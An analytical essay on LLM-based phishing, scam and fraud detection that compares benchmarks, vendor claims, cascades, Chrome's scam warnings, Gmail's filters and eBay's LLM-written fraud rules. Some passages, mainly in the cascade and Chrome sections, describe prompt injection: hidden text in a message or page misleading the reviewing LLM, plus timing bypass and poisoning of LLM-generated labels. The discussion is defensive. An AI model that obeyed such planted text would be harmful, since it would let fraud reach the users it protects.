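Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, skips the most expensive part of running an LLM, which is writing the answer. The operator sends a text, a question and the permitted answers, and Jev returns a probability for each answer. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) explains that Jev produces all its outputs in parallel instead of one token at a time. Almeida, the company's founder, also concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its low price isn't subsidised. Microsoft released a competing decision model in October, according to *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026).

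Jev is closer to a zero-shot LLM from which a program takes probabilities instead of text. It is not a conventional classifier, because nobody trained it on labelled phishing emails for this test and the operator can change the question without retraining it. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) contrasts this flexibility with BERT-type models, which are tied to a fixed set of labels.

Malik and colleagues compared Jev 1.13 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (2026) and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (2025). Lower is better in every column after accuracy.

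| System | Accuracy | Average response | Reported cost per million emails | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 79.7% | 0.58 s | $15 | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 76.2% | 1.25 s | $32 | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 78.9% | 1.04 s | $93 | 0.162 | 0.176 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.8% | 1.31 s | $102 | 0.218 | 0.232 |

Jev came first on every measure, but it would be unusable as a filter at this setting because it flagged 290 of the 760 legitimate emails (38%). It caught 725 of the 740 phishing emails, for a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 71.4%. The team with 50,000 emails a day would pay 76 cents a day and have about 19,000 legitimate messages flagged. Based on the published ranges of precision and recall, each of the LLMs also flagged more than a third of the legitimate mail. A stricter cut-off would reduce the false alarms, but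 Malik and colleagues didn't report results for one.

The limited input explains much of this. The systems received only the sender, the subject line and summary fields such as an urgency score, not the message itself, and a genuine password reminder and a fake one could look identical in those fields. A small table of such fields suits a random forest, but the study included no conventional classifier. The emails came from a dataset that an individual uploaded to the data-sharing site Kaggle, with no account of who labelled them or how.

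Some of the paper's cost figures look wrong. Gemini's run used 1,024,660 input tokens and 141,225 output tokens. At the prices listed by LLM Reference, that comes to $0.66, or about $440 per million emails. The paper reports $0.049, or $32 per million. At the higher price, Gemini would cost 29 times as much as Jev, rather than twice as much. The paper also reports a cost for Nemotron, although the researchers used an endpoint labelled "free". Jev's figure matches its list price.

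Average response time is a better measure of speed than total time, because the scripts must have sent several requests at once, and the amount of overlap differed between systems. Jev finished all 1,500 emails in 174 seconds, but 1,500 responses at 0.58 seconds each would take 870 seconds if they ran one after another, about 5 times as long. For Gemini, the ratio is nearly 8.

Other timings of Jev are similar. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives a median of 0.44 to 0.48 seconds, and in one recorded example Jev answered in 0.45 seconds while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38. That makes Jev two or three times as fast as small, quick LLMs. Almeida's claim of 40 to 200 times compares Jev with the most capable LLMs, which he says take 3 to 329 seconds to answer.

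### How far to trust a stated confidence

A cheap detector is more useful if its probabilities are reliable, because an operator can then act on the clear cases and examine the doubtful ones. Malik and colleagues measured this reliability with calibration error and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate mail).

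A detector can have a low calibration error and still have a poor Brier score. In this test, 49% of the emails were phishing, so a useless detector that gave every email a 49% chance of being phishing would have a calibration error close to zero but a Brier score of 0.25. Llama's Brier score of 0.232 is only slightly better, and Jev's 0.170 is better but still poor.

Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025), in *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, report much lower calibration errors: 0.030 for GPT-4 (2023), 0.034 for Llama 3 8B (2024) and 0.043 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder. They gave the models the text of the emails and adjusted the scores by temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant chosen on labelled emails. With a constant of 2, a stated 95% becomes 81%. Malik and colleagues did not adjust their scores, so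 the gap between the two studies suggests that a few labelled emails can correct a lot of overconfidence. It doesn't show that GPT-4 is better calibrated than the newer models.

An operator can also take an LLM's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answer tokens. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a comparison on political science texts, cites earlier work in which the confidence chat models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Anthropic doesn't report token probabilities, so users of Claude have to rely on stated confidence or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

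TypeSafe trains Jev specifically to give calibrated probabilities, but they still need checking. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) compared Jev and other models with human judgments of search results and found that none gave calibrated probabilities without adjustment. Calibration also depends on the texts. A constant fitted on test data that is half phishing would need refitting, or at least a base-rate correction, before use on an ordinary inbox.

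### A vendor's test of its competitors

Abnormal AI's *Behavioral AI vs. General-Purpose LLMs* reports a much larger gap in price and speed. Abnormal sells an email security system that combines rules, models of normal behaviour and an LLM that reviews some decisions. Between March and June 2026, the company compared this system with general LLMs on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 safe messages from its customers' mail. Each LLM had to label each message as attack, spam, graymail (bulk mail such as newsletters) or safe.

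The delays below are Abnormal's published ratios multiplied by its own median of about 0.4 seconds.

| System | Attacks labelled "attack" | Safe mail labelled "safe" | "Safe wrongly flagged" | Cost per million messages | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 99% | 99% | about 1% | about $20 | 0.4 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | 53.9% | 40.0% | 53.8% | $130,093 | 14 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 49.0% | 45.7% | 48.4% | $105,354 | 13 s |
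| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 47.5% | 11.5% | 88.0% | $21,699 | 8 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 44.4% | 17.6% | 80.4% | $79,929 | 32 s |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 13.6% | 19.1% | 77.8% | $29,200 | 8 s |
| GPT-5 Mini (2025) | 4.5% | 22.0% | 64.1% | $6,342 | 16 s |

The cost and speed gaps must depend on prompt and configuration, although Abnormal describes them as insensitive to both. Opus 4.6 cost 10.5 cents per message. At the April 2026 prices in Morph's *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), that would cover 5,000 input tokens and 3,200 output tokens, yet the verdict is a single word. Most of the money must have gone on long prompts, reasoning or both, and Abnormal set the reasoning effort to medium wherever a model allowed it. Eilertsen and colleagues, who used short emails and cheaper models, paid $100 to $300 per million emails and got responses in about one or two seconds.

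Abnormal's $20 is also an average over all mail. Cheap early stages handle most of that mail without running the behavioural model, while the LLMs had to process every message in full. The 0.4-second median is similarly a poor guide to the time taken on the hardest messages. If the reviewing LLM processes only a small share of mail, its delays don't affect the median. A purpose-built system is still very likely to be cheaper and faster than a large LLM that reasons about every email, but not necessarily by factors of 300 to 6,500.

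The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence. Both sets came from mail that Abnormal's system had already processed and its own analysts had labeled. The summary refers to "the attacks Abnormal caught". An attack that the system missed and nobody reported was very unlikely to be in the test, so a recall near 99% was to be expected.

The scoring of the LLMs was also strict. If a model labelled an attack as spam, that counted as a miss, although a mail program would probably have kept the email out of the inbox. If a model labelled a newsletter from the safe set as graymail, that counted as an error, although most newsletters are graymail. Abnormal doesn't publish the full breakdown of labels, so outsiders can't tell how many errors were of this kind.

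Abnormal's "safe wrongly flagged" column cannot be right as described. Abnormal defines it as one minus precision, the share of flagged messages that were safe. Haiku 4.5 flagged 475 attacks. If those were only 12% of everything it flagged, it would have flagged about 3,960 messages, including about 3,480 safe ones, but the test had only 1,000 safe messages. Sonnet 4.5 would have had to flag about 1,820 safe messages. Opus 4.8 would have had to flag about 628, but it correctly passed 400 of the safe messages, so it could have flagged at most 600.

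The column may give the share of safe mail that each model labelled "attack". If so, GPT-5 Mini applied the label to 64% of safe messages and 4.5% of real attacks, and reversing its answers would produce a far better detector. The figure might also include safe mail labelled spam, which would be more plausible, but this isn't stated on the page.

The table also omits Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the seven LLMs tested. According to a chart caption on the same page, it came closest to Abnormal's system, at roughly 500 times the cost. Abnormal calls the accuracy results indicative only and lists what a better test would need, including random samples of mail and the same false-positive rate for all systems.

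### Evidence that isn't in the message

Abnormal's system had data on who normally writes to whom, and the LLMs didn't. That made the comparison unfair to the LLMs, but it also points to a limitation of reading one email at a time. Suppose a supplier writes that its bank account has changed and asks for the next invoice to be paid into the new one. The message may contain no link, attachment or odd wording. Whether it is fraud depends on facts outside the text, such as whether this address has written before.

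In *User-Centric Phishing Detection*, Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar (2026) gave LLMs some of this context. For each new email, a program found the five most similar legitimate emails in the user's past mail and added them to the prompt, along with reputation reports on the sender's domain and any links. The test used 500 emails, half of them phishing.

| Model | Legitimate flagged, email alone | Legitimate flagged, with context | Phishing caught, email alone | Phishing caught, with context |
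|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.0% | 4.0% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 22.0% | 6.0% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Saba | 35.6% | 10.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.0% | 32.0% | 100% | 100% |

The reduction is large for three of the four models, all from 2024 or 2025. It is unclear how much of it came from the past mail, because the researchers added both kinds of context together. The test may also have been easier than real use. Its legitimate emails came from the users' own mailboxes and its phishing from public collections and security feeds, so the phishing was unlikely to resemble a user's past mail. If a fraudster copied a real supplier's invoice, the system would retrieve similar legitimate emails, which could make the fake more convincing. Even with context, Llama 4 Scout's 4% false-positive rate would mean a precision of 2.4% if 0.1% of emails were phishing.

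Adding context also makes the LLM more expensive. Including five past emails of 1,000 tokens each would add $25,000 per million messages with Opus 5 and $1,500 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A conventional classifier can use some of the same evidence at almost no cost, because it can be given as a few numbers, such as how often this sender has written to this recipient.

Checks based on an address's history fail when a criminal has taken over a supplier's real account, because the address has a long and normal record. *Per-sender neural network classifiers for email authorship validation* (2025) proposes training a small model on each sender's emails to check whether the named sender wrote a message. Each model needs enough past mail to learn from, so this method can't help with the first email from a new supplier.

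## Systems that combine both kinds of model

If running an LLM on every message costs too much, an operator can use a cascade, in which the LLM checks only the messages that a cheaper classifier flags as suspicious. An LLM can also describe a web page for another program to classify, label old messages to train a smaller model, or write rules for a conventional fraud detector. An attacker gains less by misleading the LLM when it has less direct control over the verdict.

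### A cheap filter in front of an LLM

Suppose one million messages arrive, 1,000 of them phishing. The first stage, a conventional classifier, flags 98% of the phishing and 2% of the legitimate mail. It sends these 20,960 messages (980 phishing and 19,980 legitimate) to the second stage, an LLM, and delivers the rest. The LLM flags 90% of the phishing and 1% of the legitimate mail it receives.

| | LLM on every message | Cascade |
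|---|---|---|
| LLM calls | 1,000,000 | 20,960 |
| Phishing caught | 900 | 882 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | about 200 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 81.5% |

The cascade makes 98% fewer LLM calls, which cuts the LLM bill for a million messages from $10,000, the price worked out earlier for short verdicts from Claude Opus 5, to about $210. It saves far more by reducing false alarms, about $245,000 if investigating each one costs $25, as Adjei and Ayivor assume.

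The false alarms fall because both stages must now be wrong about the same legitimate message. If the stages have recalls r₁ and r₂ and false-positive rates f₁ and f₂, then

cascade recall = r₁ × r₂ = 0.98 × 0.90 = 88.2%

cascade false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂ = 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02%

where r₂ and f₂ are the LLM's rates on the messages it actually receives.

The first stage also limits recall. It delivers 20 phishing messages without sending them to the LLM, so even a perfect LLM could catch only 980. The operator can raise this limit with a looser cut-off. If the first stage flagged 99.5% of the phishing and 10% of the legitimate mail, the LLM would check nearly five times as many messages, and the cascade would catch about 14 more phishing messages but raise about 800 more false alarms.

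Losing 20 messages in 1,000 is tolerable, but an attacker can make the loss much larger by targeting the first stage. The SVM that Salman and colleagues tested caught only 13.3% of spam containing look-alike characters. If a first stage did equally badly on phishing that used this trick, it would pass only 133 of the 1,000 messages to the LLM, and the LLM's ability to read altered text would not help with the other 867.

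To detect such a failure, an operator could send the LLM a random 1% of the mail that the first stage had cleared, or about 9,800 messages. Normally this sample would contain no phishing. If the first stage collapsed as the SVM did, the sample would contain about nine phishing messages, and the LLM would flag about eight of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag roughly 100 legitimate messages, and someone would have to read all the flagged mail to find the eight.

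### When both stages make the same mistakes

The estimate of 200 false alarms assumes that the LLM wrongly flags only 1% of the legitimate messages it receives. But the first stage has already flagged these messages as suspicious, and they include genuine security alerts and password reminders. An LLM that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary mail could easily flag 20% of them. The cascade would then raise about 4,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 18%.

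In the worst case, all 9,990 legitimate messages that the LLM would wrongly flag if it read the full million are among the 19,980 it receives. The cascade then raises the same number of false alarms as the LLM alone and catches slightly less phishing, but it still saves money because it makes fewer LLM calls.

Shared misses do much less harm to a cascade than to a group in which any one detector can flag a message, like the groups tested on altered spam texts. Suppose a cascade's first stage misses 20 of 1,000 phishing messages and the LLM would miss 100 of the 1,000. The cascade catches 900 if the LLM's misses include all 20, and 880 if they include none of them.

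Little published work measures how often the two kinds of model make the same errors. Rosati and Aldini, in *A methodology combining NLP, Machine Learning, and LLM*, trained three conventional classifiers on 2,000 emails and tested them on 400 others, half of them phishing. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite (2025) give a second opinion on every email. The random forest wrongly flagged 13 legitimate emails and missed 19 phishing ones. Gemini repeated one of the false alarms and one of the misses. Their counts also show how the two models would perform together.

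| Rule for flagging an email | Phishing caught | Legitimate flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest flags it | 90.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini flags it | 95.5% | 7.0% |
| Both flag it (a cascade) | 86.5% | 0.5% |
| Either flags it | 99.5% | 13.0% |

If 0.1% of emails were phishing, the random forest alone would have a precision of 1.4%, and the cascade about 15%. But the cascade's false positive rate of 0.5% is based on a single error in 200 emails, so the true rate could be almost 3%.

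The random forest and Gemini shared one false alarm and one miss, which is about what chance would produce if their mistakes were unrelated. Gemini repeated more of the other two classifiers' false alarms, 3 of the SVM's 11 and 2 of XGBoost's 10, where chance would give fewer than one in each case. It repeated none of their misses. This fits the worry about genuine emails that look like phishing, though the numbers are tiny. Gemini's prompt also appears to have included the classifier's verdict, which could have affected the overlap. Rosati and Aldini think the verdict had no influence, because Gemini's accuracy was the same whichever classifier came first.

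### Chrome's scam warnings

In this kind of cascade, the LLM can release a message that the first stage has flagged, so a phisher may get a message delivered by hiding text in it that misleads the LLM. In Chrome, the LLM only supplies evidence, and another system makes the decision.

*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes the original design, which Google launched in May 2025. It targeted pages that falsely warn visitors that their computer has a virus, then charge for a useless repair or ask for remote access. The check starts when a page does something typical of these scams, such as using a browser function that lets it take over certain keys. Chrome then uses Gemini Nano, a small LLM on the user's computer, to extract signals from the page's contents, such as the page's purpose. It sends these signals to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying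 dangerous sites, which combines them with other information about the site to decide whether Chrome should show a full-page warning.

The LLM seldom runs because few pages trigger the check, and it runs in the background, so it doesn't delay the page. A warning can presumably appear after the page has loaded, which is acceptable for a scam that needs a long phone call but would often be too late to prevent password theft.

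Google ran the model on the user's computer because the average malicious site lasts less than ten minutes and may be gone before Google's crawlers visit it. A check inside the browser covers new sites immediately. It also examines the page the visitor receives, which matters because malicious sites can show crawlers a harmless version.

This design limits what a prompt injection can achieve. Hidden text might make Gemini Nano mistake a fake virus alert for a genuine support page, but it can't change the evidence Safe Browsing has from other sources. The benefit depends on how much weight Safe Browsing gives the LLM's answer, which Google hasn't published. A domain that is ten minutes old has hardly any reputation, so the LLM's answer could be most of the evidence. Bawa and colleagues list prompt injection among the exploits they were still studying with other researchers. They also mention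 "timing bypass", which probably means delaying the scam until the check is over. A scammer could also avoid the behaviour that triggers the check, so the LLM would never receive the page.

*Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google replaced the on-device model with a more powerful Gemini model on its servers in October 2026. The check now also covers fake antivirus and browser-update pages. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model assesses which brand the page represents, what the page is for and how likely it is to be a scam. Safe Browsing still makes the final decision, using the domain's reputation and other signals.

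Moving the model can keep both advantages of the original design, because the browser still supplies the page's text. Users also no longer need a computer that can run the model. TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* gives the size of Chrome's on-device model as 4.27 GB. Users lose some privacy, however, because the text of some pages now goes to Google. Google says Chrome sends it only when a site shows strong signs of a scam, and that Google doesn't keep it or train on it.

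Google still favours on-device models for private conversations. Its scam detection for phone calls runs on Pixel phones in twelve countries, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announces its extension to Samsung's Galaxy S26 in the United States. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes work with Singapore's government technology agency on small Gemma models that check private chats for scams without sending anything to the cloud.

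In October, Chrome also gained a milder warning for sites that resemble known scams but might be legitimate. The cost rule for setting thresholds explains why this is useful. Suppose a missed scam costs 80, a false full-page warning costs 20 and a false mild warning costs 2. If users heed both kinds, a full-page warning is worthwhile when the chance of a scam is above 20%, and a mild one is worthwhile above 2.4%. Google accordingly expects to show more warnings. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Google gave no thresholds, no estimate of how many more warnings there will be, and no way for the owner of a wrongly flagged site to appeal.

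There is little evidence that this approach works. The LLM check is part of an optional Chrome mode called Enhanced Protection. In May 2025, Bawa and Parakh wrote in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* that this mode made users twice as safe from phishing and other scams as the standard mode. By October 2026, Google's figure was ten times. Pogorelec explains that the newer figure compares the average number of warnings that users of each mode see.

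Google's measure counts false alarms as protection. Suppose standard users see one correct warning a year, and Enhanced Protection users see two correct warnings and eight false ones. The second group would be "ten times safer" on this measure, despite receiving only twice as many correct warnings. People who choose Enhanced Protection may also visit different sites. Google doesn't seem to have published a false-positive rate for the LLM check or a test of how much it adds to the rest of Safe Browsing.

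### Gmail's LLM and RETVec

Gmail also uses an LLM, which Google trained on phishing, malware and spam. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credits this new model with blocking 20% more spam than before. The LLM also reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. A separate model supervises Gmail's other defences. When they flag a risky message, it evaluates hundreds of signals and chooses which protections to apply.

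It isn't clear what the 20% is a percentage of. Wen also says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If Gmail as a whole had started blocking 20% more of the same mail, it could have blocked at most 83% of it before, and at least one spam message in six would have reached an inbox. The figure therefore probably describes one part of the filter, or includes some of that season's surge in email. Wen gives no false-positive rate and doesn't compare the LLM with a conventional classifier trained on the same mail.

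Wen also says that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. This figure is closer to what users experience, but it reflects all the security features Gmail had added over the year and doesn't measure how much legitimate mail went missing.

Reviewing user reports may matter more than the blocking. Reports are unreliable labels because people also report newsletters they forgot signing up for. An LLM could sort the reports to supply cleaner labels for training a small, fast classifier, without delaying anyone's mail. Wen doesn't say whether Gmail uses the reviews this way.

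Google reuses Chrome's verdicts by adding newly discovered dangerous sites to its blocklists, which also protect people who haven't turned on Enhanced Protection. One check involving an LLM can then protect every later visitor, whose browser only has to look up the address. But a wrong entry blocks a genuine site for everyone, and a phisher who misleads a labelling LLM could cause the classifier trained on its labels to treat similar fraud as harmless. Having people check a sample of the labels, as Stripe's experts did for card testing, reduces that risk.

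In an earlier improvement to Gmail, in 2023, Google used RETVec, a small model that turns words into lists of numbers in a way that tolerates misspellings, invisible characters and look-alike letters. RETVec has only about 200,000 parameters and feeds its output to a larger text classifier. The improvement used no general LLM. It addressed a serious weakness, since look-alike characters badly hurt the fine-tuned BERT's performance in the SMS tests.

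Google's results for RETVec, quoted in Li's *Gmail spam detection has received its ‘largest defense upgrades in recent years’*, include false positives, unlike its figures for the LLM. RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false-positive rate by 19.4% and cut the use of Google's specialised AI chips by 83%. These are relative changes, and Li doesn't give the baselines. A false-positive rate of 0.1%, for example, would have fallen to about 0.08%.

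A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so a 38% rise means the baseline was at most 72.5%. The baseline was probably the rate of a single text classifier, since it can't be Gmail's overall rate. RETVec's 38% and the LLM's 20% therefore aren't comparable, but RETVec shows that a better way of reading characters can catch more spam with less computing.

### Rules for a frozen fraud detector

An LLM can also help a detector without running on live traffic. *Patching the Blind Spots*, a November 2026 study by four eBay researchers, uses LLMs to write extra rules for a fraud detector built from boosted trees. The detector stays unchanged because other systems at the company rely on its scores and cut-offs.

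Earlier filters reject many suspicious transactions, and nobody learns whether those were fraudulent, so the detector trains only on the transactions that got through. For testing, the company approves a small group of transactions regardless of their scores.

First, a program summarises the detector. It lists the features the trees use most. It then uses SHAP, a method that divides a score into contributions from each feature, to find the features that do least to raise the scores of fraudulent transactions. For each of these features, the program adds a table of the fraud rate at different values.

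The LLM receives the summary and a request to think like a fraudster who knows which features the detector watches. It writes 50 rules, each based mainly on a neglected feature. One rule from a DeepSeek model flags transactions with an unusually high number of failed payments to the same address within 14 days and a high value for the buyer's segment. The model's reasoning was that repeated failures suggest someone is testing stolen cards. In past data, fraud was about 72 times as common among transactions that matched this rule as among all transactions.

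A program then checks every rule against labelled transactions and discards those that can't run or that don't find more fraud than average. This catches many of the LLM's mistakes. On eBay's data, for example, 44% of the DeepSeek model's rules named features that don't exist.

Each surviving rule gets a lift, which is the fraud rate among the transactions it matches divided by the fraud rate among transactions with similar scores. The program estimates it only from transactions that score above the cut-off. The new score is

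logit(new) = logit(old) + log(lift₁) + log(lift₂) + …

with one term for each rule that the transaction matches. The logit of p is log(p / (1 − p)), so adding the logarithm of a lift has the same effect as multiplying the odds by that lift. The old score enters as a rank. A transaction that scores higher than 90% of others has odds of 9 to 1. If it matches one rule with a lift of 4, the odds become 36 to 1, which moves its score to 97.3%.

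The researchers ran three open LLMs with 27 to 35 billion parameters ten times each, averaged the scores from all usable runs and converted the average back to the detector's original scale. The existing cut-off therefore still applies, and removing the rules restores the old scores exactly.

When a customer pays, the computer only checks some conditions and looks up a few numbers. No LLM runs during the payment, so there is no added delay or charge per payment, and fraudsters have no live prompt to tamper with. The LLM wrote the rules beforehand from statistical summaries of past transactions, and people can read these rules before anyone turns them on.

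Fraudsters can still adapt to the rules. If failed payments to one address raise the score, they can spread the payments over several addresses. In principle, they could also distort the statistics by making many transactions before the next set of rules is written, though that takes much more effort than putting a sentence in an email.

### How much the rules helped

The researchers compared the detector with and without the rules by measuring the change in recall at the same precision and the change in precision at the same recall. Both changes are in percentage points, averaged over several cut-offs.

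| Test | Change in recall | Change in precision |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental eBay detector, January–March 2026 | +2.26 | +1.60 |
| Public bank-account data, seven test sets | −0.13 to +0.27 | +0.02 to +0.30 |
| Older production detector, March–September 2026 | +13.18 | +5.64 |

These comparisons don't hold the number of alerts fixed, as a team that can review only so many a day would need, but the published results for individual cut-offs give a good idea of the effect. At one cut-off for the experimental detector, the rules raised recall from 52.4% to 54.0% and precision from 38.0% to 38.7%. For every 1,000 frauds, the detector would catch 540 instead of 524, with about 855 false alarms either way, so analysts would have only about 15 more alerts to review.

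Updating the experimental detector with newer data worked worse than adding rules. Even a small, carefully tuned update reduced recall at equal precision by 7.69 points, and after full retraining the detector couldn't match its earlier precision at any of the cut-offs. The researchers attribute this to bias in the training data. However, they describe the December 2025 data as unbiased, so if the updates used that month's data, bias can't be the whole explanation. The failure at every cut-off may mean that something was wrong with the retraining. The researchers also didn't try the standard remedy of giving more weight to kinds of transaction that the earlier filters usually reject.

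On the public data, where the training and test populations match, the rules made almost no difference. Results also varied unpredictably with the LLM. Rules from a Qwen model (2026) raised recall on eBay's data the most, by 3.88 points, but reduced it on six of the seven public test sets. Rules from the DeepSeek model (2025) did slightly worse than no rules on eBay's data but were the best from any single model on the public data. Averaging all three models avoided the worst results of each.

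The statistical work around the rules mattered as much as the rules. When the researchers pooled the rules and scored each transaction only by how many it matched, recall at equal precision fell by about 25 points on eBay's data. They say the study's main gap is that they didn't compare the LLMs with a conventional program that searches data for rules, which might have found equally good ones. They argue that such a program could find only patterns already present in a small sample, while an LLM can suggest others from general knowledge.

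The largest gains came in a test that replayed recorded transactions through an older detector that eBay had used in production. The researchers set the rules using data from February 2026 and left them unchanged for the next seven months. Precision at equal recall improved in every month, although in May and June the improvement was within the margin of error. The 13-point gain in recall overstates the improvement because the detector's precision was nearly the same at all the cut-offs tested, so a small improvement in precision allowed a much looser cut-off.

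eBay withholds this detector's actual precision and recall, so a gain of 5.64 points could mean going from 20% to about 26% or from 80% to about 86%. An older model probably also has more room for improvement than a new one, and the replay didn't include a retrained version for comparison. Since eBay hasn't used the rules on live payments, no fraudster has yet had a reason to work around them.
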